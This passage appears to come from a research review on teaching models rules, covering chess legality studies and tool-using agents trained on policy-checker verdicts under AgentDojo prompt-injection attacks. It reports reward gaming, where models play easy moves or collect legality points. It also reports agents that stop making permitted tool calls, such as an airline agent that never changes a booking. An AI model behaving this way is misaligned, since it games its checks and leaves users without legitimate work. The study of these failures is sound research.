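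Vafa and colleagues also tested whether each network treated the same continuations as legal after two different openings that led to the same board. The random-game network passed 98% of these tests, and the championship network passed almost none.

They found a similar pattern in street navigation. They trained three transformers to give turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, each on a different kind of route: 2.9 million shortest paths, 31 million near-shortest paths that allowed for traffic, and 91 million random walks. On ordinary test routes, nearly every turn the three networks predicted was possible. When they replaced 10% of turns with other possible turns, the share of valid routes fell to 8% for the first network and 3% for the second, but stayed near 100% for the third. The second network was larger than the first and trained on ten times as many routes, but it did no better.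 The variety in the random walks seems to have mattered more than their number.

### Equal numbers of expert and random games

The Othello comparison has a serious flaw because the random-game network trained on nearly 180 times as many games as the championship one. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained one chess model on 500,000 random games and another on 500,000 expert games, then tested each on unseen games of its own kind. The models chose legal moves 96.3% and 96.4% of the time, respectively. The amount of data may therefore explain much of the difference between the two Othello error rates.

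Balogh and Jelasity trained a model on a larger collection of human games, 16 million from Lichess, and 99.85% of its moves were legal in ordinary tests. But it often failed against an adversary that made only legal moves and chose the ones most likely to provoke an illegal reply. The model failed a game if it replied illegally or wrongly declared the game over. This happened in about 38% of games that began with familiar openings, 67% of those that began with ten random moves by each player, and 86% of those that began with thirty random moves by each player.

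Training on random games did not solve this problem in chess. A model trained on 10 million of them failed in 97% of games against the same adversary, about half the time by declaring the game over too soon. Random games may have been enough for Othello because its rules are simpler.

Balogh and Jelasity also trained models on the full set of legal moves. The target gave equal probability to every piece that could move, then equal probability to every square that piece could reach. This target is close to a permission label applied directly to the output that chooses the action.

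| Training games | Legal moves, trained on the move played | Legal moves, trained on all legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 95.39% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 99.85% |
| 500,000 expert | 96.40% | 96.71% |
| 8 million by chess engines | 99.77% | 99.91% |
| 16 million on Lichess | 99.85% | 99.98% |

The labels did not help with random games, as one would expect if the moves in those games already sample the legal set. With the 16 million Lichess games, they reduced the share of illegal moves from 0.15% to 0.02%. However, a model trained this way no longer learns which legal moves are good.

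These models also failed more often in games against an opponent that moved at random, 91% of the time compared with 11% for the models trained on Lichess games. But the comparison is unfair to them, since their games lasted about 130 moves on average instead of 50. This is probably because they played aimlessly, while the Lichess models soon won. Many of them broke down suddenly after 150 moves, the length of the longest training games.

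An auxiliary loss did much less. Balogh and Jelasity kept the ordinary training and added a head that reconstructed the board from the features the model used to predict moves. With the Lichess games, the head got almost every square right, but the share of legal moves went from 99.85% to 99.83%. In games against an adversary that tried to confuse this head, about 98% of the model's illegal moves were also illegal on the reconstructed board, so the model played them even though its features contained the information needed to reject them.

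The gradients of the two losses were almost at right angles, which suggests that the two heads used separate parts of the features. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, changing the board features changed the moves the model predicted.

### Smaller datasets and rare rules

The chess results depend on a lot of data. With Toshniwal's smallest training set, which had 15,000 games or 1.1 million moves, the network's first choice was legal only 74% of the time. In some training runs, Toshniwal randomly inserted a letter naming the piece before some of the moves, which helped a lot at that size. The game histories used for testing never included these letters.

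| Training games | Legal first choice, no labels | Legal first choice, piece labels |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 88.4% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 97.0% |

With 15,000 games, the piece labels cut the number of moves the piece couldn't make from 168 to 20. They didn't help with blocked paths or king safety, which they didn't describe. The network predicted the labels with the same output it used to predict moves, which may be why they helped when the separate board head did not. But the board-head experiments also used far more games, and by 200,000 games the piece labels no longer helped either.

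Many rules also come up less often than those of chess. Every chess move shows how some piece moves, and a player is in check on about 7% of boards. A refund deadline might matter in a tiny fraction of a shop's conversations. Vafa and colleagues give the extreme example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and the only illegal move is to use a full column. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. An agent that had never learned the refund deadline could likewise have a very low violation rate across all conversations.

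A model already well trained in a domain may need few examples to learn a missing rule. Within the first million tokens after Marosi and Antal restored the training signal for replies to check, a third of the model's probability moved away from moves that ignored the check. Those million tokens were 0.9% of the data that a new model needed to learn the rule to their standard.

### When experts break the rules

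Lichess rejects illegal moves, so its records contain none. A shop's records probably include some broken rules. Suppose staff pay cash for 5% of late returns, against the rules. The imitation loss is lowest when the agent gives cash the same 5% probability, so an agent that samples from its probabilities will break the rule on about one late return in twenty. An agent that always takes the most probable action will follow the rule, unless staff usually make an exception for some group of customers, such as regulars, in which case it will pay cash for every late return from that group.

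Expert chess players do often depart from the formal rules in one way, by stopping early. About 70% of the Lichess games ended before checkmate or another ending set by the rules, usually because someone resigned. Balogh and Jelasity had the Lichess model choose moves for both sides, replacing any illegal move by White with a legal one. The model wrongly ended 21% of games and made an illegal move in only 3%. Copying resignations probably explains some of these false endings, but a model trained on engine games that all ended properly still produced them in 14% of games. Training on the full set of legal moves instead, using the same Lichess games, reduced false endings to 2%.

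## Language models fine-tuned on chess with legal-move questions

Adding a second head that reconstructed the board did not make Balogh and Jelasity's chess model play more legally. A language model doesn't need a second head, because a developer can pose the extra task as a question, which the model answers with the same output it uses to name a move. The extra training then changes all the parts of the network that choose the move, although the model may still learn to treat the two kinds of question separately.

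Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, trained three open models this way: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Olmo-3-7B-Think. The main task was to name the best move in a position, as judged by Stockfish. The training loss was again a weighted sum of the imitation loss on the best-move examples and the loss on each kind of auxiliary question, with every weight set to 1. The training data had 100,000 best-move examples and 200,000 auxiliary ones, all with a synthetic chain of reasoning that the model learned to reproduce along with the answer. The test used 5,000 other positions.

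### Two notations and three kinds of question

Kim and colleagues wrote the positions in two notations. FEN puts the whole board on one line, with letters for pieces and digits for runs of empty squares, so a row with a white pawn and a black knight in the middle becomes 3Pn3. The ASCII version draws an eight-by-eight grid, in which the same row is ". . . P n . . .". Before any chess training, Qwen3-8B scored 47% in ASCII and 4% in FEN when it had to write out the board after a move. Part of the gap came from answers in the wrong format. When asked to find the best move from a FEN position, Qwen3-8B often drew the ASCII board first.

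The auxiliary questions came in three kinds:

- Surface questions treat the board as text, and ask the model to copy a row, reverse it or count a character.
- Static questions ask for facts about the position, such as how many knights White has or which side has more material.
- Dynamics questions are about moves. Some ask for the board after a given move (next-state questions), and others ask for a legal move.

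A legal-move question asks for only one move. In the sample answer, the reasoning lists White's pieces, picks a bishop, follows each diagonal until a piece blocks it, and chooses one of the squares reached. This covers only one piece's moves, so it is less complete than a permission label for every action. Because some rules rarely apply, Kim and colleagues included extra positions with checks, pinned pieces, pawn promotions and en passant captures.

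### Extra questions compared with extra best moves

The table shows the share of positions in which each model found the best move, averaged over three training runs. The models in the "with dynamics" columns trained on the same 100,000 best-move examples plus the 200,000 dynamics questions.

| Model and training notation | Same notation, best moves only | Same notation, with dynamics | Other notation, best moves only | Other notation, with dynamics |
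|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, FEN | 0.181 | 0.192 | 0.146 | 0.153 |
| Qwen3-8B, ASCII | 0.181 | 0.201 | 0.168 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-14B, FEN | 0.199 | 0.223 | 0.161 | 0.166 |
| Qwen3-14B, ASCII | 0.206 | 0.226 | 0.194 | 0.202 |
| Olmo-3-7B, FEN | 0.172 | 0.185 | 0.152 | 0.077 |
| Olmo-3-7B, ASCII | 0.176 | 0.199 | 0.157 | 0.185 |

In the notation they trained on, all the models did better with the dynamics questions, by 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points. The gains were small but appeared in all six comparisons.

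The models with dynamics questions also trained on three times as many examples, which alone could explain the gains. To check, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on more best-move examples instead. In ASCII, its accuracy rose from 0.206 with 100,000 examples to 0.214 with 200,000 and 0.222 with 300,000. The model trained on 100,000 best moves and 200,000 dynamics questions scored 0.226. The last two scores differ by only 20 of the 5,000 test positions, which could easily be chance. So adding dynamics questions improved accuracy about as much as adding the same number of best-move examples, even though dynamics questions don't reveal the best move.

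Replacing the dynamics questions with 200,000 surface or static questions gave smaller and less consistent gains. This comparison serves part of the purpose of Caruana's shuffled labels, because it shows that not every extra task helps equally. The control is imperfect because it matches the number of examples but not their length. A surface answer takes a few lines, while a next-state answer averages about 260 tokens even in its short form, so the dynamics questions probably gave the model more text to learn from. Training on legal-move questions with wrong answers would have been a cleaner test.

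Next-state questions and legal-move questions each helped Qwen3-14B modestly on their own, and combining them helped more, especially in ASCII. It seems plausible that they teach different things, since next-state questions cover what a move does and legal-move questions cover which moves are possible. However, the whole gain can't be attributed to the legal-move questions.

### Positions in an unfamiliar notation

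Kim and colleagues also tested each model on the notation it hadn't trained on. The positions come from the same source, so this tests whether the model's chess skill depends on how the board is written.

Training in ASCII carried over to FEN better than the reverse. With dynamics questions, Qwen3-14B scored 0.202 in FEN after training in ASCII, but only 0.166 in ASCII after training in FEN. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the notation of the auxiliary training, but most of it also appeared in the models trained only on best moves, which scored 0.194 and 0.161. Most of the gain from the dynamics questions didn't transfer. For the two Qwen models, the questions added less than a point in the notation the model hadn't been trained on, compared with 1 to 2.4 points in the one it had.

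Olmo gave the most extreme results in both directions. Dynamics questions in ASCII raised its accuracy in FEN from 0.157 to 0.185. Dynamics questions in FEN improved its accuracy in FEN but halved its accuracy in ASCII, from 0.152 to 0.077, a drop that testing only in FEN would have missed. One failed training run would not explain the drop, because two runs at 0.152 and one at zero would still average about 0.10. Kim and colleagues don't break down the failures, so Olmo may have misread the board, named illegal moves or answered in the wrong format.

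Training in both notations might prevent this. On next-state questions, Qwen3-8B got 61% of boards exactly right in FEN after training on FEN alone, and 74% after training on an equal mix of FEN and ASCII. The mix lowered its ASCII score from 93% to 91%. Kim and colleagues didn't try the mix on best moves.

The advantage of ASCII may not extend to other models and games. *LLM CHESS* (2025) found that o4-mini played better with FEN than with ASCII, while Grok 3 Mini played about equally well with both. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small models to play tic-tac-toe. Their best model chose the best move 73% of the time when the prompt described the board in words and 44% of the time when it used an ASCII drawing.

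### The missing count of illegal moves

All these chess results measure how often a model finds the best move, not how often it breaks the rules. A model that scores 0.226 is wrong in 77% of positions, but Kim and colleagues don't report, in their main results or appendices, how many of those wrong answers are illegal moves rather than weaker legal ones.

Fewer illegal moves could explain the whole gain or none of it. Suppose the model trained only on best moves plays an illegal move in 10% of positions and finds the best move in 22.9% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 20.6%. If adding the legal-move questions cut illegal moves to 1% and changed nothing else, accuracy would rise to 22.7%, almost exactly the improvement that Kim and colleagues found. But the model could also have improved by choosing better among legal moves while playing just as many illegal ones.

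Kim and colleagues also measured how much each move reduces the player's estimated chance of winning. For Qwen3-8B in ASCII, the dynamics questions lowered the median loss from 8.0 to 6.4 percentage points and the mean from 22.0 to 20.9. These results don't settle the question, because an illegal move gives an engine no position to evaluate and Kim and colleagues don't explain how they treated such moves.

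The only evidence about legality comes from a different task, in which Qwen3-8B wrote commentary on a given move. Training first on best moves and dynamics questions in ASCII raised the share of correct claims in the commentary from 44% to 51%. But the model trained this way also wrote more illegal sequences of moves than the original Qwen3-8B. This is weak evidence that the questions made the model worse at following the rules, because it tended to write longer sequences, which gave it more chances to include an illegal move, and the test had only 50 examples.

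Best-move accuracy can't be used to measure legality, because one can change without the other. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on chess explanations, then trained it in several further stages, ending with reinforcement learning. On 100 test positions, the share of moves that were legal rose from 38% to 61%, while the share that matched Stockfish's top move stayed flat.

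A model can also lose a game by making illegal moves. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) notes that Kaggle's Game Arena, where language models play each other at chess, gives them no list of legal moves, and a model forfeits if it fails to produce a legal move in four attempts.

### Training the skills separately

Kim and colleagues argue that the auxiliary questions work best when the model trains on them and the main task together. They cite a comparison between joint training and separately trained skills, but that comparison was about next-state prediction and didn't involve best moves.

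Qwen3-8B had to convert a chess board from FEN to ASCII, make a given move on the ASCII board and convert the result back to FEN. After training on complete examples of this procedure, it got 91% of boards exactly right. Versions trained on the three steps as separate tasks, without ever seeing them combined, got less than 0.5% right, whether or not the three sets of examples used the same positions.

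These models reproduced about 64% of the board's rows correctly, which is worse than copying the old board. A chess move changes at most two of the eight rows, so copying would have scored at least 75%.

This shows that a model can train on every step of a procedure and still fail to combine the steps. That is a reason to doubt that training an agent to answer questions about a rule will also make it consult the rule when it acts. The result doesn't show how well a model would choose moves if it had learned the rules in a separate stage.

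### Choosing legal moves and listing them

Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, did count illegal moves. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on several kinds of chess data, using 15 million tokens each time, and followed this with reinforcement learning on about 8,000 examples. After each stage they measured how often the model's chosen move was legal. They also asked it to list every legal move for a particular piece, and scored the list as

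|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A is the set of moves the model listed and B is the set of legal ones. If a rook has four legal moves and the model lists three of them plus one illegal move, the score is 3/5, or 0.6. Each test had 400 examples.

One of the datasets resembled permission labels expressed in words. Its questions included whether a given move was legal, how many legal moves a piece had and whether a king was in check. A program generated the answers and gave extra weight to difficult cases, such as a move that looks possible but leaves the king in check. In another dataset, the answer was just the best move, with no reasoning.

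Each pair of figures in the table gives the result before and after reinforcement learning. "Easy moves" are pawn moves at the edge of the board and small back-and-forth moves by a king or rook.

| Main fine-tuning data | Chosen moves that were legal | Listing score | Easy moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned move choices only | 34% → 82% | 0.26 → 0.17 | 4% → 55% |
| Reasoned answers to all four test tasks | 37% → 73% | 0.37 → 0.44 | 5% → 48% |
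| Rule questions | 44% → 72% | 0.49 → 0.58 | 3% → 40% |
| Best moves | 44% → 93% | 0.42 → 0.66 | 4% → 31% |
| Sequences of best moves | 48% → 85% | 0.46 → 0.63 | 2% → 64% |
| Best moves mixed with the other data | 60% → 90% | 0.44 → 0.67 | 3% → 14% |

The original model chose legal moves 8% of the time and had a listing score of 0.26. Fine-tuning on any of the datasets made it choose legal moves more often. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on rule questions had the best listing score, but it chose legal moves 44% of the time, the same as the model trained on best moves. After reinforcement learning, the best-move model was ahead on both measures.

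Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the rule questions were too easy. When they trained a smaller model on each dataset, it learned to predict 63% of the tokens in the rule answers with near certainty, compared with 29% of those in the best moves. To find a good move, a model has to work out much of what the rule questions ask, and more. This fits the finding that chess networks can learn legality from moves alone. The same may not hold for a rule like the refund deadline, which good demonstrations might hardly reveal.

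In a separate test of questions about the rules, the rule-question model scored 58% after reinforcement learning and the best-move model scored 34%. Yet when they played, 28% of the rule-question model's moves were illegal, compared with 7% of the best-move model's. The best-move model's advantage therefore didn't come from becoming better at answering questions about the rules.

The two models that played the most legal moves showed a similar mismatch between listing legal moves and playing them. Dionisopoulos and colleagues' best model, which had eight times as much fine-tuning and twice as much reinforcement learning, chose legal moves 98% of the time and had a listing score of 0.87. OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b had a better listing score, 0.96, but chose legal moves only 94% of the time.

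Mixing the best moves with the other data, including the rule questions, raised the share of legal moves before reinforcement learning from 44% to 60% without using more tokens. After reinforcement learning, the two models were about equal, but the one trained on mixed data relied on easy moves half as often. Because this mix included several kinds of data, the rule questions may not have caused the improvement. Kim and colleagues also found that adding other kinds of chess data to best moves can help.

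### Fewer illegal moves through easier ones

In most of these experiments, reinforcement learning included practice at listing legal moves, which could explain why the listing scores rose. The exception was the model trained only on choosing moves. The share of its moves that were legal rose from 34% to 82%, but its listing score fell from 0.26 to 0.17.

It did this partly by avoiding harder moves. More than half its moves were easy ones, which are often legal and need little understanding of the position. Its legal moves averaged 0.52 on a scale where the worst legal move scores 0 and the best scores 1, about what a random choice among legal moves would get.

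Avoiding harder moves explains only part of the improvement. Even if all 55 easy moves in every 100 were legal, 27 of the other 45 must have been legal too, or 60%, compared with about a third before reinforcement learning. The same calculation for the rule-question model gives at least 53%, up from at most 45%, so most of its improvement may have come from playing easier moves.

In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on discussions of chess and on games between language models, then rewarded it based on Stockfish's analysis of its moves. The model got better at listing legal moves, even though it wasn't specifically trained to do so.

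The design of the reward affects how strongly the model favours easy moves. Kshirsagar first added points for legality to points for quality. The model collected the legality points, and its moves became worse than before reinforcement learning. In the final version, every illegal move scored −1 and only legal moves could earn points for quality. But even a reward like this can favour easy moves if the model often makes mistakes. A safe move worth 0.5 has a higher expected reward than an attempt at a move worth 1 if the attempt has more than a 25% chance of being illegal, because at 25% the attempt's expected reward is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.5.

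Reinforcement learning can improve move quality much more than Kim and colleagues' dynamics questions did. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from largely the same group, reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on chess puzzles from 0.212 to 0.534. The experiments with dynamics questions stopped after imitation, so it's unclear whether a gain of one or two points would survive reinforcement learning.

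Dionisopoulos and colleagues tested their models on positions from Mészáros and colleagues that had extra pieces or unusual combinations of pieces. Each position had at least one checkmate to find. The rule-question model found a checkmate in 6.3% of positions before reinforcement learning and 3.7% after it, while the model trained on sequences of best moves went from 5.8% to 8.2%. The scoring counted only checkmates, so a legal move that missed the mate scored the same as an illegal one.

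## Tool-using agents trained on a policy checker's verdicts

Tool-using agents are language models that act by calling tools (functions such as "send money" or "delete file"). A banking agent's rules forbid actions that would work, such as sending money to the wrong account, whereas illegal chess moves are invalid. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) trained tool-using agents on the verdicts of a checker, a program that compares each call with written rules. Yu varied which verdicts reached the agent, so the experiments show fairly clearly what the verdicts contributed.

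### How the checker judges a call

Yu ran the agents in the banking, travel and workspace suites of AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated accounts, inboxes and files. The benchmark tests agents with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a bill, hoping the agent will obey them as if they came from the user.

AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu, Kim and Choi (2026, *NOMOS*) wrote a one-page security policy for each suite and compiled it into rules. They had a language model propose rules for each policy sentence five times, then used a majority vote and mechanical tests to choose which to keep. Each rule names certain tools and a condition. For example, the main banking rule blocks a payment unless the user named the recipient or the recipient appears in the account's history.

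To apply such a rule, the checker tracks where each fact came from. Text in a tool result never counts as something the user wrote, so an attacker can't get a payment approved by planting an email that says the user approved it. The checker doesn't call a language model at runtime, so it always gives the same verdict on the same run, and Yu could apply it to stored runs.

These rules are much more like the refund deadline than the rules of chess, because they permit or forbid the same payment depending on a detail from earlier in the conversation.

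### From verdicts to training examples

Yu had Qwen3-8B attempt the training tasks repeatedly, which produced 2,351 runs. For each run, the checker counted the calls it would have blocked, and the benchmark recorded whether the agent completed the user's task.

The agent first learned to imitate 158 of its own runs, all of which completed the task without a violation. It then trained on 113 pairs, each with a good run and a bad run from the same task. The bad run ended right after the first call that the checker would have blocked. The method, direct preference optimization, uses the loss

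L_pref = −log σ( β · [ log( π(good) / π₀(good) ) − log( π(bad) / π₀(bad) ) ] )

Here π is the probability the model gives a run, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β was 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the good run more probable relative to the bad one. Yu also kept an imitation loss on the good runs, with a weight of 0.3.

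The verdicts only determine which runs are selected, and the loss acts directly on the probabilities the agent uses to choose its actions. The agent has no permission head and never predicts a verdict. Selecting recordings couldn't help in the shop example because nobody had ever paid cash after the deadline, but here the untrained agent breaks the rules often enough to supply the missing examples.

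### Bad runs with and without violations

Yu switched the checker off and tested the agents on 23 user requests that they had not trained on. Each request was paired with every attack in its suite, for about 240 runs per agent. A run counted as violating if it contained at least one call that the checker would have blocked.

| Runs imitated | Bad runs in the pairs | Violating runs | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
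|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Successes | None | 30.8% | 5.4% | 35.4% |
| Successes without violations | None | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Successes without violations | Runs with a violation | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |
| Successes without violations | Any failures | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Successes without violations | Failures without violations | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
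| Successes without violations | Successful attacks | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |

Using the verdicts to remove violating runs from the successful ones worked little better than imitating all successful runs, because only 71 of the 570 successful training runs contained a violation. Using the verdicts to choose the bad runs for preference training cut the share of runs with violations to 10.3%. When the bad runs contained no violations, the share was 31.9%, no better than after imitation alone. So preference training needs examples of rule-breaking to make an agent follow the rules.

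The other two kinds of bad run fit this pattern. About 55% of the ordinary failures and 54% of the successful attacks contained a violation, and both agents ended up with violations in about 20% of their runs. Labels for successful attacks miss forbidden calls that don't achieve the attacker's goal and include some attacks that the rules don't cover.

The agent trained on pairs whose bad runs had no violations had only 73 pairs, but that doesn't explain its result. When Yu cut the violation pairs to 73 as well, the agent trained on them had violations in 6.2% of its runs. The two agents' pairs also came from a different mix of suites, with the largest difference in banking (30 pairs versus 6). But in travel the agents had similar numbers of pairs, 57 and 51, and had violations in 0% and 45% of runs, respectively.

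The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only 23 requests. On the runs that every agent could finish, choosing bad runs with violations instead of violation-free ones reduced the share of violating runs by 27 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11 to 45). The advantage over attack labels was 12.5 points, with an interval that almost reached zero.

The same checker chose the training examples and scored the tests, so an agent that had learned to exploit its gaps would look compliant. AgentDojo records successful attacks independently of the checker, and their rate also fell, from 12.4% to 0.5%. But the agent trained on attack labels resisted attacks equally well and broke the rules in twice as many runs, so attack resistance is a poor measure of rule-following.

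A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gave a similar result but with a greater loss of completed tasks. The share of its runs with violations fell from 37.3% to 10.2%, while its task completion rate fell from 48.6% to 38.0%. Filtered imitation alone had raised the completion rate to 52.5%.

### Cutting a run at the denied call

Preference training lowers the probability of everything the agent did in a bad run, including the harmless steps. A run that ends right after the blocked call always contains the forbidden action and nothing after it, while one that ends at a random point may stop before the agent has done anything wrong.

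Random cuts raised the share of violating runs from 9.2% to 16.9%, with one training run for each method. On the runs that all agents could finish, the difference was 6.9 points (confidence interval 0 to 17.3). Even with random cuts, the agent broke rules less often than the one trained on ordinary failures. Choosing the right runs therefore accounted for most of the reduction in violations, and cutting them in the right place probably reduced violations further.

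Cutting runs at a precise point helped little when the runs were badly chosen. Yu also cut the successful attacks at their first write action, meaning a call that changes something, such as a payment or a calendar entry. The share of runs with violations fell only from 22.0% to 19.8%, perhaps because the first write action was often permitted.

### An unseen attack template and an unseen suite

All the training attacks used one template to present the injected instructions. With a new template, the share of runs with violations fell from 37.7% before training to 11.0% after, compared with 33.2% for the agent with violation-free bad runs. This rules out memorised wording as the reason for the drop, but the attackers' goals were the same as in training.

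In a harder test, the agent trained on banking and travel but not on the workspace suite, so the requests, attack goals and rules in workspace were all new to it. The share of workspace runs with a violation still fell from 34.8% to 16.7%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 34.8% to 42.9%. An agent that had also trained on workspace committed violations in 14.1% of runs.

Most of the gain came from the two workspace tools that also exist in the travel suite. The table gives the share of workspace runs with a violation through each tool.

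| Tool | Also in training suites | Untrained | Trained on banking and travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create calendar event | Yes | 22.6% | 8.3% |
| Send email | Yes | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| Delete email | No | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Delete file | No | 3.9% | 8.3% |

Yu suggests the agent learned a general tendency not to act on a target the user hasn't named. The results for the shared tools fit that explanation, but they would also fit an agent that had only become reluctant to use those tools.

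### Agents that stop using a tool

Yu counts permitted and forbidden calls separately, and the counts show avoidance. The figures below are calls per 100 runs for the untrained agent and for an agent trained on all three suites, where the bad runs were those with violations.

| Suite and tool | Forbidden, before | Forbidden, after | Permitted, before | Permitted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, send money | 91.1 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 2.2 |
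| Travel, create calendar event | 21.4 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| Workspace, create calendar event | 25.8 | 8.6 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Workspace, send email | 28.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Workspace, create file (no rule) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

The banking agent went from 11 permitted payments in 45 runs to one. This drop overstates the lost work, because the rules also permit some payments that attackers ask for, and the share of banking tasks completed stayed at 40%. The damage is clear in travel, where both test requests that needed a write action needed a calendar event, and the agent's success on them fell from 64.3% to zero. The average across suites does not show this drop, because success on write tasks in workspace rose by about enough to offset it.

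The workspace calendar looks worse still. After training, every event that the agent created there was a forbidden one.

In another test, the agent did tell permitted calls from forbidden ones. Yu found 41 points in training runs where the agent could call a tool with either a permitted or a forbidden target. The untrained agent made the permitted call 8 times and the forbidden call 23 times. The trained agent made the permitted call 10 times and never made the forbidden one, so it hadn't stopped making calls altogether. But it made neither call in the other 31 cases, and the 10 permitted calls were all payments or emails. It never booked a hotel or created a calendar event. Some of these situations also appeared in its training pairs, though the smaller model showed the same pattern without that overlap.

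Yu's explanation is that the training data must show a guarded action (one that a rule restricts) in both permitted and forbidden contexts. If cash refunds occur only in the shop runs that break the rules, "never pay cash" fits the data as well as "never pay cash after 30 days" and is easier to learn. The compliant training runs contained no legitimate payments, which would explain the banking agent's behavior.

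However, this condition isn't enough. The compliant runs included 25 legitimate calendar events in travel, and the agent still stopped creating them. Yu then rebuilt the pairs so that no tool had more than twice as many bad examples as legitimate uses. Overall task completion rose to 43.9%, and 11.0% of runs violated the policy, but the agent still failed every travel task that needed a write action. The agent kept creating files at a steady rate, but no rule restricts that tool, so this result doesn't show what else is needed.

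One-sided examples can make a model reluctant to act even without training. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that adding refusal examples to the prompt lowered seven models' scores on two tests of legitimate tool use, by 4.3 and 2.4 points on average. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Shang, Du and colleagues avoided one-sided data by training a separate guard model on equal numbers of compliant and violating tool calls. Every violation in their tests uses a permitted tool, so a guard can't identify violations by the tool's name alone.

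### An airline agent that never changes a booking

The clearest case of avoidance came from the airline part of τ²-bench, where an agent talks to a simulated customer and can book, change or cancel flights. Yu first trained agents to imitate a larger model's compliant runs, then trained them on preference pairs, this time using 16 hand-written rules. The results cover 20 tasks with three attempts each.

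| Training | Tasks completed | Write actions per conversation | Write actions that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 3.20 | 88.5% |
| Imitation, airline runs | 23.3% | 0.73 | 40.9% |
| Imitation, airline and retail runs | 35.0% | 0.75 | 33.3% |
| Imitation, airline runs and another agent's successes | 40.0% | 0.78 | 46.8% |
| The same, then preference pairs | 31.7% | 0.00 | None made |

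The last agent made no write actions in 60 conversations. It broke no rules and completed more tasks than the untrained agent, presumably because the right response to some customers is to change nothing. On those two measures alone, it might have seemed a success. The imitation results are less certain because about half of the test tasks also appeared in those agents' training data.

Preference training failed here because the bad runs contained many of the same booking changes that the tasks require. The filter could not help much either, because 95–99% of successful runs were already compliant. The benchmark checks whether the database ends in the correct state, so a run that makes a forbidden change usually fails the task.

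That overlap between success and compliance can vary within airline service. In untrained runs by the larger model, 17 of 98 successes broke a rule. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) notes that the checks in the newer τ³-bench don't establish compliance with every policy. It relabelled the runs and found at least one violation in 123 of 164 runs by one open model and 151 of 163 by another.

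### Rewarding the compliant action

Avoidance is also a risk when an agent learns by trial and error. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) penalised each rule-breaking action during reinforcement learning. With the penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every training run, the same problem that the simulated network attacker had.

Their remedy keeps the reward for completing the task and adds one for compliant steps, such as checking a precondition before acting. They also gave the agent a few scripted examples so that it would encounter compliant behaviour early enough to be rewarded for it. On a benchmark of computer commands, violations fell from 3.7 per episode with the outcome reward alone to 0.7 with the added reward, while useful actions rose from about 4 to 13. Both agents completed only about a tenth of the tasks, though, so it's unclear how well the method works for a capable agent.

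Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, rewarded compliance directly. Their rules describe a procedure, such as which tools to call, in what order and how often. The compliance score is

C = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules)

Suppose a task has one rule about the order of calls (weight 4), one about the number of calls (weight 3), and one about exact inputs (weight 1). An agent that makes the right calls in the wrong order scores 1 − 4/8, or 0.5. Many of the rules require a call, so an agent can't score well by doing nothing.

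Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B on 300 short exercises with arithmetic tools that had neutral names such as "tool_a". Half the reward was for compliance, a quarter was for the correct answer, and a quarter was for how closely the agent's calls matched a reference sequence.

| Test | Compliance, before | Compliance, after | Correct answers, before | Correct answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
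| Two procedures left out of training | 0.63 | 0.80 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| Unfamiliar tool names | 0.65 | 0.77 | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| Longer benchmark tasks | 0.56 | 0.78 | 13.4% | 57.2% |

The gains on unfamiliar procedures and names suggest that the agent learned to follow instructions in order rather than memorising particular sequences. It got worse at one kind of exercise, a fixed pair of nested loops, where correct answers fell from six out of seven to one out of seven. Elkoussy and Perez think the untrained agent had been passing almost by accident, with very short runs.

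These results are weaker evidence than Yu's of what the verdicts contribute, because the trained model is compared only with the untrained one. The rewards for correct answers and matching sequences might have produced much of the improvement without any compliance score. Also, unlike in the late refund case, the rules never conflict with the task, because the agent gets the answer by following the procedure.

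### When the checker is wrong

Yu's checker blocked some actions that users had asked for. One rule permits a calendar event only if the user has requested a change, which it checks by looking for twelve words and phrases such as "schedule" and "update". "Add" is not among them, so the checker blocked the event when a user asked the agent to add one. Another user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the checker blocked the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill.

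The checker made this kind of mistake in 26 of the 71 successful training runs that counted as violations. Filtering removed those 26 runs from the examples the agent was trained to imitate, so it saw fewer permitted uses of the tools it later avoided. More runs of the same tasks wouldn't have helped, because the checker would have blocked the legitimate action every time.

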